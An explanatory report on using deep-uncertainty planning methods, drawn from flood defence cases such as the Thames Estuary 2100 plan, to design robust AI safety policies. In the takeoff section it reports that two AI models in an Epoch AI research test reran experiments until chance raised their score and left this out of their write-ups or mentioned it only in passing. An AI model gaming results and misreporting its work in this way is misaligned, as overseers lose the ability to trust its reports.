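# Designing AI safety policies that stay robust across deeply uncertain futures

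## What deep uncertainty is and why AI safety policy faces it

Decision making under deep uncertainty is a family of planning methods for choosing a policy when nobody can give odds that everyone accepts. Flood planners, water agencies and climate planners use it. They test proposed policies against many futures, look for one that does tolerably well in most of them, keep options open where they can, and decide in advance which observations would make them change course.

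AI safety policy has begun to take a similar shape. Since late 2023, AI companies have published promises to adopt certain protections if their systems turn out to have certain dangerous abilities, and a few governments have begun to turn parts of that practice into law. The people who write these policies face an acute form of the planners' problem. They disagree about how fast AI will advance, who will have it, how it will work and what would make it safe.

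### Known odds, agreed odds and no agreed odds

A bet on a fair die is a simple case of known risk. The gambler can't predict the throw but knows that each face has a one in six chance of coming up, and can therefore work out what the bet is worth. If a bookmaker charges $1 a throw and pays $5 for a six, the gambler gets back about 83 cents per throw on average and loses about 17 cents.

A weather forecast involves ordinary uncertainty. A 30 percent chance of rain comes from models and past records, so it is less reliable than the odds for a die and may be somewhat off. But a farmer and an insurer can both accept the figure and then calculate with it as they would with the die's odds.

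Standard decision theory generalises that arithmetic. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes the theory's basic table, which has a row for each available action, a column for each possible state of the world, and a consequence in each cell. The decision maker assigns a probability p(s) to each state s and a value u(a, s) to the consequence of action a in that state, then picks the action with the highest sum of p(s) × u(a, s) over all the states.

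*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Any one of these problems is enough to prevent the parties from calculating the expected value of their options. Two well-informed camps with confident but incompatible estimates also face deep uncertainty when they have to decide together.

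AI safety policy faces all three kinds of uncertainty. On how actions lead to outcomes, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) reports a lack of consensus about how extreme risks from AI arise and how to manage them. On likelihood, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, finds it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or stop, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically. And people who agree on the facts can still disagree about values, such as how much risk of catastrophe would justify giving up the benefits of models that anyone can download and modify.

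Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that if governments wait until people properly understand what an AI system can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They compare this to the start of a pandemic, when border closures are most effective and officials know the least. But a government that acts too early can entrench measures that do not work. Bengio and colleagues call this choice between waiting and acting early the "evidence dilemma" in their 2026 report.

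### What goes wrong when a plan rests on a forecast

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls the way experts usually inform policy "predict-then-act". Analysts make a best estimate of the future, then recommend whatever does best if that estimate is right. This works well when the prediction is accurate and uncontroversial, but otherwise it tends to lead to deadlock or overconfidence.

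Deadlock arises because the argument over the forecast decides the argument over the policy. If the strictness of an AI rule has to depend on when dangerous systems will arrive, someone who expects them next year and someone who expects them in forty years must agree on the date before they can discuss the rule, and they won't agree. Opponents can also stall a measure by casting doubt on the forecast, without showing that the measure is a bad idea.

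Overconfidence is harder to see while it is happening. Lempert and colleagues give an example from US terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 2001 insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress passed a federal guarantee against very large losses. When the guarantee came up for renewal in 2007, the question was whether it cost taxpayers money or saved it. Much depended on how generously a future Congress would compensate uninsured owners after an attack, which nobody could predict. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury needed a figure, assumed that Congress would pay nothing, and concluded that the guarantee was expensive. RAND's analysts instead ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. The guarantee saved money over a very wide range of them, and almost any assumption about compensation other than zero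 would have reversed the official conclusion. Congress renewed it. (RAND is describing its own success here, but the flaw in the zero is plain enough without RAND's word for it.)

Forecasts about AI have also been wrong. The mathematician Terence Tao predicted that FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would "resist AIs for several years at least". Kolt and colleagues recount that earlier models had solved 2 percent of the problems, but OpenAI's o3 model solved more than 25 percent. Tao's prediction was better informed than almost anyone else's would have been, and a government that had timed its preparations by it would have looked prudent. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that relying on predictions under deep uncertainty can undermine public trust in the experts who make them.

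The alternative is to start from the policy. Helgeson illustrates this with a stylised study of the reservoirs that serve Boston. The analysts required the existing system to have a 95 percent chance of meeting demand in full in any year, then worked backwards to the combinations of temperature and rainfall under which it would fall short of that standard. Climate scientists then had to judge only whether the future would be too dry or wet enough, instead of supplying detailed odds for every variable. This approach loses some detail, because "too dry" covers both a slight shortfall and a disastrous one.

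### How the planning methods developed

Much of this work began with an argument about war games at RAND. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics there challenged colleagues who championed computer simulations of combat to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if the models couldn't be trusted to predict.

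RAND analysts developed assumption-based planning in the early 1990s to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. The method needs no simulation. Planners take a written plan and list its load-bearing assumptions, meaning those that would make the plan fail if they proved false. They ask which of these assumptions could fail during the plan's lifetime. Then they look for actions that would make this less likely, prepare others in case an assumption fails anyway, and choose warning signs to watch for.

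Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues set out in their 2003 study, brought computers back for a different purpose. The analyst runs a model hundreds or even millions of times, each time with different assumptions, and searches the results for the conditions under which a policy fails. No single run has to be right, but the analyst hopes the runs vary enough that one will be close to what happens.

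From 2001, related work on adaptive policies set specific values for the signs that planners watch, so that reaching a value would trigger a response. Dutch water researchers built on this and in 2013 published a method for arranging measures in sequences, with each measure ready to take over from the one before. The Delta Programme, the Netherlands' national programme for flood protection and fresh water, uses a version adapted to its needs.

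### Robust policies, adaptive policies, signposts and triggers

A robust policy performs acceptably across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. An adaptive policy states in advance how it will change as events unfold. Robust policies are often adaptive in practice, as Lempert and colleagues observe, but a policy can have either property without the other.

A driver crossing a desert who loads enough spare fuel for any detour has a plan that is robust but not adaptive. Her plan is adaptive if she watches the gauge and turns off to refuel when she has 150 kilometres of range left. The gauge reading is her signpost, an indicator she watches to see whether the plan still suits the conditions. 150 kilometres is her trigger, the value at which she begins an action she has already decided on. Whether this plan is also robust depends on how far she is from a pump when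 she reaches the trigger. If the next one is 200 kilometres away, she will run out of fuel even though she followed the plan.

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California, adopted a 25-year plan that did not account for climate change. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated cases that varied the climate, costs and how successfully the plan was carried out. In about 120 cases, the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the agency's best estimate. High costs arose from a combination of three conditions: rainfall fell by a tenth or more, less of it seeped into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

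The analysts then kept the plan's early steps but made it adaptive. Every five years, the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand (the signpost) and take corrective action if the gap exceeded a preset size (the trigger). This change cut the expensive cases from about 120 to about 30. The agency eventually chose an adaptive plan with some extra early investment in recycling and storage, which reduced the number to 25.

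In this case, a fixed plan with every available improvement built in from the start would also have removed almost all of the vulnerability, though it was harder to carry out. This matters for AI policy because it shows that adaptation is only one way to be robust, and that heavy early precaution is a competing option. The simulation also assumes that the agency always notices the gap and responds without delay, whereas AI companies and governments can miss a gap or put off responding to it.

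### The AI policies at issue

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Most cover cyberattacks, AI systems that act on their own, and help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The frameworks center on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated protective step if an AI system reaches a stated level of capability or risk.

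*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, gives an example of an if-then commitment. It applies if a model could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky's threshold is a model that would give someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, a better than 10 percent chance of success. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from extracting such advice, and must store its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can.

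Planners call the test results a signpost, and they call the result that sets off the protections a trigger. AI writers often call the trigger a tripwire. Nobody can directly test the real-world danger, so developers mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology and chemistry. Some also leave a margin by acting when a dangerous capability seems near. That margin is reasonable because, as Bengio and colleagues warned in 2023, tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out.

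The scheme is attractive because it avoids the deadlock over when the dangerous model will arrive. People who expect it soon can support the commitment because it will soon bring strong protections, and people who never expect it can support the commitment because it will require little beyond some testing. Karnofsky acknowledges that the scheme does not suit every risk. Harms that build up through many small incidents have no single moment that would trigger a tripwire, and voluntary promises alone are unlikely to stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities.

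Several people contributed to the idea. In 2023, Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to define what they called responsible scaling policies, and the first companies published such policies late that year. He credits the phrase "if-then commitments" to another paper. The publication Transformer names METR, the researcher Paul Christiano, Karnofsky and the British government among the pioneers. In a 2023 paper, Bengio and colleagues urged companies to make such commitments until regulation was ready. They wanted governments to go further and set rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows.

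Company safety frameworks are the most developed AI safety policies. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, according to the 2026 report. National and regional rules are newer. The European Union's AI Act sets safety and transparency duties for general-purpose models, California's Senate Bill 53 requires incident reporting and transparency about safety frameworks, and South Korea has a law on "high-impact" systems in critical sectors.

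International arrangements are less extensive and mostly voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers pledged to define intolerable risks and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twenty signatories, eight of which had not published the framework they promised.

Nearly all of these policies provide for their own revision, but that does not make them adaptive in the planners' sense. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists periodic updating as a feature that company frameworks share. But a review date is not a trigger, because it does not specify which findings would change the policy, or how. Kolt and colleagues see the same gap in law, noting that the EU can amend its list of high-risk AI uses but that it is unclear what information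 would lead it to do so. They do not consider this necessarily a defect, since rules that try to foresee every contingency have problems of their own. That is a fair point, but a planner would still want a few triggers for the assumptions the policy depends on most.

AI policies rest on assumptions about three things in particular: takeoff, distribution and paradigm. Takeoff is the speed and shape of AI progress once AI does much of the work of improving AI. A rule that allows six months for an outside audit depends on AI not changing much in that time. Distribution is the spread of advanced AI capability among companies, states and the public. Promises by a handful of developers offer much less protection once others can build equally capable models. Paradigm is the basic technical approach developers use to build the most capable systems. A test designed around one approach may measure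 the wrong thing under the next.

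## How flood planners build plans that change course

Flood defences also rest on assumptions, mainly about how fast the sea will rise and how much rain will fall. A dike can last for generations, so its designers have to commit to a plan long before they know which assumptions were right. Over the past two decades, planners in the Netherlands, Britain and New Zealand have tried to deal with this by working out how much change each possible measure could withstand before another is needed.

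*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out the Dutch researchers' method of the same name in ten steps and tries it on a simplified version of a real case, the IJsselmeer. This large lake lies behind a dam that keeps out the sea, and much of the Netherlands draws on it for fresh water in dry summers.

### From a definition of success to a list of measures

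The planners start by defining success, in figures where they can. For the IJsselmeer, Haasnoot and colleagues set three requirements: no floods over the next 100 years, water shortages no more than about once in ten years, and no harm to nature. They also wrote down what they did not know. In their scenarios, summer rainfall could rise by about 3 percent or fall by 19 percent, the sea could rise by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and the Dutch population, then 16 million, could shrink to 12 million or grow to 24 million.

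Next they assessed how the existing system would perform in those futures with no new policies. It looked adequate for about 30 years, but would probably miss its targets after that.

The third step is to collect a long list of measures that could close the gap. The water authorities could store more water by letting the lake rise in spring, or draw the lake down further during a drought. Farmers and towns could reduce their demand by using water more efficiently, growing crops that tolerate drought and salt, or giving up some farmland. Some of these measures need almost no construction, while others would require rebuilding dikes and sluices around the lake.

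In the fourth step, the planners identify the conditions under which each measure would no longer meet its objective. They call these conditions the measure's adaptation tipping point. A measure can reach this point without anything collapsing. For example, if the authorities have raised a lake's water level by 10 centimetres, the lake holds as much water after its tipping point as before, but the country now needs more.

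### Why a tipping point is a condition before it is a date

In 2006 the Dutch meteorological institute published new climate scenarios, and planners had to revise every strategy that depended on the old ones. The government asked for a way of planning that would not need redoing each time climate scientists updated their work, and that request led to the idea of tipping points.

Suppose an embankment meets its safety standard until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. Engineers can calculate that figure from the embankment's height and the local tides, without predicting climate change. The date when the sea reaches that level depends on how fast it rises. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a monitoring review by the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, reports that tide gauges at Southend, near the mouth of the Thames, recorded a rise of about 3.6 millimetres a year between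 1990 and 2018. At that rate the embankment would meet its standard for about 140 years. The highest scenario in the official projections is a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. That averages a little over 10 millimetres a year, so the sea would rise 50 centimetres in less than 50 years. If the projections change, the planners only need to recalculate the date.

Haasnoot and colleagues call the date a measure's "sell-by date" and express it as a range. They think a rough estimate is enough, such as "probably 50 years, but at least 40 and at most 60." For the IJsselmeer, they had no model fast enough to simulate every measure in every scenario, so they estimated the ranges from expert judgment and earlier studies.

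| Measure for the IJsselmeer | When it stops being enough | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run the existing system with more flexible lake levels | 2030–2040 | Little or none |
| Raise the lake by 10 cm, using existing structures | 2050–2060 | Little or none |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 | Low |
| Raise the lake by 60 cm in spring | 2070–2090 | Low |
| Raise the lake by 110 cm in spring | After 2100 | Moderate |
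| Switch to crops that tolerate drought or salt | After 2100 | Moderate |

These dates depend on the target as well as on the climate. Haasnoot and colleagues had stated a standard of one shortage every ten years, but newer model results indicated that their pathways in effect followed a much stricter standard of one every 100 years. Under the looser standard, the existing system might last about 50 years instead of 30. Climate research would not have revealed this 20-year difference, because it came from the target. Haasnoot and colleagues also note that policymakers sometimes prefer to keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to work out a tipping point.

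### How to read the map

In the fifth step, the planners draw the measures as a map that looks like a metro map. Time runs from left to right, and each measure has its own coloured horizontal line. The line ends at a terminal, a short vertical bar, when the measure reaches its tipping point. Circles mark the transfer stations, where planners can change to a different measure. The reader starts at the left on the line for current policy and traces a route to the right-hand edge. Every route that reaches the edge meets the minimum standard throughout, so planners choose between these routes by comparing their costs and side effects, which they list on a scorecard next to the map.

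Haasnoot and colleagues' sample map covers 100 years. Current policy starts missing its targets after four years, and the planner can then switch to any of four measures. Measures A and D meet the targets for the rest of the 100 years in every scenario. Measure B lasts only about five years before the planner has to switch again, so it makes sense only if it is cheap or the extra time is needed. Measure C lasts to the end in every scenario except X, in which the planner would have to switch to A, B or D.

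The IJsselmeer map has two time axes under the same set of lines, one for moderate climate change and one for severe. Each terminal therefore marks two different dates, one on each axis.

Planners leave some routes off the map. Starting with the biggest construction project would be illogical, because it may turn out to be unnecessary and will still be available later. Other routes disappear because of decisions made for different reasons. If the government protected the lake's shores by installing huge pumps and holding the water at its present level, it could no longer raise the lake to store fresh water. Haasnoot and colleagues accept that the map works best when there is one main objective. With two, each objective has its own map, and somebody has to keep track of which routes on one close routes on the other.

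### Choosing a route and deciding what to watch

The planners then pick preferred pathways, usually two to four, to suit people with different outlooks. In the Dutch example, people who trust the government to control nature would manage the lake's level. People who put the environment first would reduce demand by changing crops or moving farms, and people who trust markets would count on better technology. These pathways diverge later in the century, but some share steps, and all three groups could accept more efficient water use as a start. People can therefore agree on what to do now even if they would never agree on what to do in 2080, which helps avoid the deadlock that forecasts tend to produce.

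The seventh step adds signposts, triggers and the actions that will follow. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest watching how much land farmers cultivate and which crops they grow, because these figures change slowly and are easy to collect. Peak river flows vary so much from year to year that it is very hard to tell whether a changing climate has affected them, even though they seem more relevant to flooding. The trigger also has to come well before the tipping point, since most measures take years to plan and build. Calculating a trigger value from this lead time takes separate work, which Dutch researchers have since attempted for the Afsluitdijk, the dam that closes off the lake.

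The eighth step turns all this into a plan, which separates what must happen now from what can wait. The plan also includes actions to take now so that later measures remain possible, which conventional plans tend to leave out. The Netherlands would not need to raise the lake substantially before about 2080, but if developers fill the low shoreline with ordinary houses before then, raising the lake may become politically impossible. So the plan includes building rules for the shoreline today. Engineers who have to replace a sluice anyway can build the new one to cope with a higher lake. The last two steps are to carry out the first measures and start monitoring.

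### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The most developed plan of this kind is for London. The Environment Agency and its partners published the first version in 2012, based on a sea level rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100, and made sure they could extend the defences to cope with as much as 2.7 metres. The plan covers 330 kilometres of walls and embankments as well as the Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates across the river at Woolwich. Together they protect 1.42 million people.

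The walls and the Barrier have different tipping points. The walls downstream of the Barrier have to hold back storm tides, which occur when a storm in the North Sea drives extra water into the estuary. The walls upstream can be lower because the Barrier's gates close before a storm tide arrives. The Barrier reaches its tipping point when the sea is too high for it to protect central London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year.

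For the upstream walls, the agency has set the limit at an average of 50 Barrier closures a year. As the sea rises, more ordinary high tides will threaten to spill over these walls, and the operators will have to shut the Barrier each time. If they shut it too often, they can't maintain it properly and it becomes less reliable. Before the average reaches the limit, the upstream walls have to be tall enough to contain more of these tides with the Barrier open.

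According to *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the Environment Agency has fixed the height that the defences must reach in each phase, and only the dates can change. The plan, which covers property worth £321 billion, separates conditions from dates, as the Dutch researchers recommend.

The agency follows ten indicators to decide whether the dates should move. Three are sea level, extreme water levels and river flows. Two are the condition of the defences and how the Barrier is operating. The other five cover people and property, erosion, habitat, the social and commercial value of the riverside, and public attitudes to flood risk. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* sets out a cycle in which staff check the indicators every five years and update the whole plan every ten.

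The largest decision is what to do about the Barrier, and the agency has kept seven options open. It could upgrade the present Barrier, either alone or with four areas of marsh that would store flood water. It could build a new barrier with a single set of gates at either of two sites further downstream. Or it could have a barrier with two sets of gates and with locks for ships, at either of the new sites or at Woolwich. The costs and benefits of the first four options are now very close. On current projections, the agency can't justify the three options with locks, but it expects to need one of them by 2120 whatever it chooses first.

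Keeping seven options open is difficult because the agency needs rights to the land for all of them until it chooses, and demand for land in the estuary is very high. In December 2025 the agency published maps of two areas where a new barrier might go, one of 4 square kilometres and one of 7.

### What the first full review changed

The agency finished its first full review in 2023. The table compares the main deadlines before and after.

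| Step | 2012 plan | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| First raising of downstream defences | 2040 | 2040 |
| First raising of upstream defences | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decision on the Barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Upgraded or new barrier in operation | 2070 | 2070 |
| Second raising of upstream defences | 2100 | 2090 |

A planner would count this as a success. The agency found that it had less time than it thought and made a major deadline 15 years earlier, while it still had decades to act. But the reasons for the changes differ a little from what the theory would suggest.

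The number of Barrier closures had not risen by a statistically significant amount. The sea had been rising faster in recent decades, but at roughly the pace the original plan assumed. But the agency had adopted the highest scenario in the 2018 climate projections, because so much was at stake in London, and had raised its estimate of the normal height of spring tides. In 2021 its staff expected those two changes to make the upstream date earlier. They also thought the first downstream deadline might move later, because they had lowered their estimate of the starting level for storm tides. Other studies were still under way, and the downstream date ultimately did not change.

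The Environment Agency moved the decision on the Barrier earlier to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction starts, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The 2070 date did not change, so the sea was not expected to reach the Barrier's limit any sooner, but the agency had concluded that the response would take longer. Similarly, it now allows 10 to 15 years to plan the new defences downstream, instead of 5.

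On the Thames, a public body reviewed the plan because it had a duty to do so every ten years, not because a signpost had crossed a trigger. It used new forecasts and better estimates of lead time along with its own measurements. This process is less automatic than the theory, and probably safer. The Barrier's operators closed it 50 times in the year to mid-2014, but they have closed it more than ten times in only two other years since it opened in 1982. A trigger that fired after a single year with 50 closures would have started a building programme because of one stormy winter.

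The plan also depends on defences that the agency does not control. The agency is responsible for only 12 percent of the estuary's roughly 3,000 fixed defences, or 39 percent by length. Private landowners and other organisations look after the rest. In London, an 1879 act lets the agency maintain a neglected wall and recover the cost from the owner. Outside the area the act covers, the agency has no express power to force an owner to do the work. The share of defences in the required condition had slipped from 98.6 percent to 97.5 percent in five years, just below the 98 percent target.

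### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands uses pathways on a national scale. The Delta Programme's guide for planners includes the IJsselmeer example, and the programme reviews its main decisions and regional strategies every six years. The first review led it to update both in 2021, as the Delta Programme explains in *The approach*. The second ran from 2023 to 2026. Before it ended, the Delta Programme reported that all its areas expected to have to adjust their strategies.

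Money has become the main difficulty. In September 2026 the delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, delivered the results of the second review and told the government it must at least double its spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing. DutchNews.nl (2026) puts current spending at just over €11 billion a year, or about 1 percent of GDP. Verdaas said even 2 percent would not prevent all the damage. He had already warned that the national fund for this work was too small, mainly because more dikes needed upgrading than the Delta Programme had thought.

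Here too the review has worked, because the government has learned something unwelcome while there is time to respond. Ministers may still not pay for the response. An adaptive plan can put off spending until it is needed, which is much of its appeal, but the later bills then go to politicians who never agreed to them. Setting money aside in advance would help, but it would use up some of the savings from waiting.

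### Hawke's Bay

Three councils on the east coast of New Zealand's North Island have worked since about 2014 on a strategy for a stretch of coast that is losing land to the sea. Community panels chose a pathway for each of nine places. At Clifton, for instance, the councils would leave things as they are for 20 years, rely on a sea wall for the next 30, and then move people and buildings away from the shore.

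With only those dates, the pathway is a timetable, so the councils held workshops with residents and staff to agree on the conditions that nobody was willing to live with. Traverse Environmental's *Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazard Strategy Adaptation Thresholds Development Report* (2022) lists the results. One is that, more than once in five years, a flood cuts off an essential service to most of a community for at least 48 hours. Another is that half of the properties cannot get building insurance against coastal hazards. Residents can recognise these tipping points without knowing anything about sea level projections. However, the workshops had not yet included the perspectives of local Māori.

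The next job was to set triggers early enough for the councils to respond. Traverse Environmental estimated that adding gravel to a beach takes months, building a structure on the shore takes years, and moving a community takes at least ten years. Traverse was still working on the triggers when it wrote the report. A literature review for the project found no case anywhere of planners developing and using a full set of warning signals, triggers and thresholds for natural hazards.

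The councils' plan then stalled over funding, before there was anything to monitor. The first round of works would have cost local ratepayers between NZ$11 million and NZ$34 million. In January 2025 the regional council voted unanimously not to go ahead with the strategy in its existing form. Hamilton-Irvine (2025), in *Hawke's Bay*, reports that councillors were worried about what households could afford and were still dealing with the damage from Cyclone Gabrielle. The other two councils cut their contributions later that year.

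By March 2026 councillors were openly arguing about who should pay. In Hall's *Hawke’s Bay coastal v inland flood protection priorities at issue* (2026), one of them objected that the whole region would pay to protect a few expensive properties whose owners had chosen to live by the sea. The chairman of the coastal hazards group replied that many people on the coast are not wealthy, and that the council had let them build there. Meanwhile the region was spending more than NZ$250 million on river flood protection, most of it from central government. A cyclone had made the flood risk hard to ignore, whereas coastal erosion is slow.

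By 2020, New Zealand's Ministry for the Environment was already studying the councils' difficulties in putting the strategy into practice, in *Challenges with implementing the Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy 2120*. The councils have still done some useful work, such as building rock walls at the most exposed spots and topping up the beach at Westshore. But this work mostly responds to damage as it occurs, which is the approach the strategy was supposed to replace. The Hawke's Bay Regional Council's *What happens next* describes another round of consultation on options and funding, which the council expects to inform its long-term plan for 2027.

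### How well adaptive plans have worked

The Thames plan has the best record of the three. Its managers changed course for stated reasons, well ahead of time, and without starting again. The Dutch programme has also revised its strategies more than once, but its latest review calls for far more money than the government now spends. In Hawke's Bay, the community agreed on pathways, and even on what it would find intolerable, but failed to take the first expensive step.

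Some of the difference probably comes from the institutions. The Thames and the Dutch delta each have a permanent body responsible for running the reviews. In Hawke's Bay, three councils shared the work, did not settle who would lead it until late in the process, and still have not settled who will pay. More is also at stake in London than in Haumoana, so it is easier to find money to keep the sea out. Three cases are too few to show how much each factor matters.

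The Thames plan has also been tested less than it appears, because so far the agency has mostly changed dates on paper. It does not have to choose a replacement for the Barrier until 2040, or have it working until 2070, and only then will it be clear whether future officials are willing to pay for what the plan requires. London could still end up like Hawke's Bay, with a good plan and a dispute over paying for it.

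Almost no direct evidence shows whether adaptive plans lead to fewer floods or lower costs than conventional ones. The horizons are too long, and a century without floods would not show that an adaptive plan was better, since a fixed plan might have done equally well. Haasnoot and colleagues cite an older warning from RAND researchers that watching a single plan over time can't prove that a planning method works without a competing plan for comparison. For this reason, they tested their own method on a simplified case, and concluded only that it deserved further use and testing.

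## Describing the AI futures a policy must survive

The list of unknowns for AI policy is less orderly than the Dutch planners' list for the IJsselmeer, because it includes who will build the technology and how. To sort such a list, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) divide everything that bears on a decision into four parts, which RAND analysts label X, L, R and M.

X stands for the outside uncertainties, which affect the result but are beyond the decision maker's control. L stands for the policy levers, or available actions. M stands for the measures used to judge the results. R stands for the relationships that determine how well a given choice of levers scores on those measures in a given state of the world. In a flood study, these relationships are usually a computer model of the river, while for AI they are mostly rough arithmetic and expert judgment.

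### One rule in four parts

Suppose a government turned Karnofsky's example of an if-then commitment into law. Any developer that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model would have to test every six months whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the model reached a set score, the developer would have to restrict access to it and secure its weights against theft.

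| Part | Contents for this rule |
|---|---|
| Outside uncertainties (X) | Takeoff, distribution and paradigm; how well the test predicts real danger |
| Policy levers (L) | The size threshold, the time between tests, the score that triggers protections, and the protections themselves |
| Relationships (R) | How much a model's abilities grow between tests; how soon other developers match it; how closely training size tracks danger |
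| Measures of success (M) | How many people could get dangerous help; how long a dangerous model goes unprotected; the cost to developers and users |

Filling in the table exposes assumptions that the rule leaves unstated. For instance, the size threshold works only if small training runs do not produce dangerous models, which depends on the paradigm.

The table is also specific to one decision maker. A single company can do little about how widely AI capability spreads, so that spread is an outside uncertainty for the company. The US government can influence it through export controls on chips or rules about publishing weights, so some of it belongs in the row for levers in the government's table.

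### Takeoff

Informed views of takeoff range from no takeoff to one that is over within months. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), does not rule out either a stall or a sharp acceleration by 2030, and neither does the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. In the OECD paper's slowest scenario, AI stays about as capable as it was in 2025. In its fastest, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. The experts consulted for the paper had little confidence in their own predictions.

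Two studies from October 2026 measured how well AI can already do AI research, and their results seem at first to disagree. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight research problems. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem became the standard. The study then compared how much computing time the model and the human needed to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours to match the score an expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

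The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled every three months since. Each attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had models carry out a whole research project. Epoch chose a training technique that human researchers had published too recently for the models to have seen it. It then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent something comparable, with 3,000 hours of chip time each. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain after Epoch adjusted for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical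 experiments until chance produced a better score. Sol's write-up left this out, and Fable 5's mentioned it only in passing. Newer models whose training data probably described the human technique still did not match it.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problem, a reliable score and a competent programmer, whereas Epoch's models had to find an idea and carry it out. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of their problems, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by half or slightly more, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. None of the 540 model submissions they sorted by originality contained a component new to the literature. The quality of the final results, ignoring the computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

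Neither test isolates the skill of choosing what to study. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. Together, the tests show AI getting much faster at well-defined AI research but not yet supplying new methods. Much of the disagreement about takeoff is over whether it needs new methods or only a great deal of fast, cheap refinement.

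The disagreement matters for the biological weapons rule because tests are six months apart. In that time, a quantity that doubles every 14 months grows by about a third, while one that doubles every three months quadruples. A safety margin that is generous at the slower rate could be useless at the faster one. These figures only illustrate the problem, because skill at choosing experiments is not the same as knowledge of pathogens.

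Forecasts are just as sensitive. In what they call a naive extrapolation, Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecast of AI progress, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Better measurement may not resolve this uncertainty soon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

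### Distribution

*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes a range of ways AI capabilities could be distributed. At one end, ten or more companies in several countries have similar capabilities. In the middle, there is one leading project in the United States and one in China. At the other end, a single company or state has a lead that nobody can close. The report came out of a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held with the Canadian government in March 2025.

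The rule binds only developers the government can reach, and once someone beyond its reach publishes the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can recall them.

The number of companies able to train the most advanced AI models can shrink even as more developers become able to reproduce those companies' earlier work. Hobbs and colleagues report that the cost of the computing used to train the most advanced models rose by a factor of 2.8 a year from 2015 to 2024, which tends to reduce the number of companies that can compete. They also report that the computing needed to reach any fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, matching a model that only the richest company can train today would take an eighth as much computing in two years.

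Which of these groups matters depends on the danger. An amateur who wants to make a pathogen needs a model above some fixed level of ability, whether or not a better one exists. For that risk, the figure to estimate is the delay between the first dangerous model and the first such model that anyone can download. If the worry is that one company or state could dominate the others, the gap between the leaders matters more.

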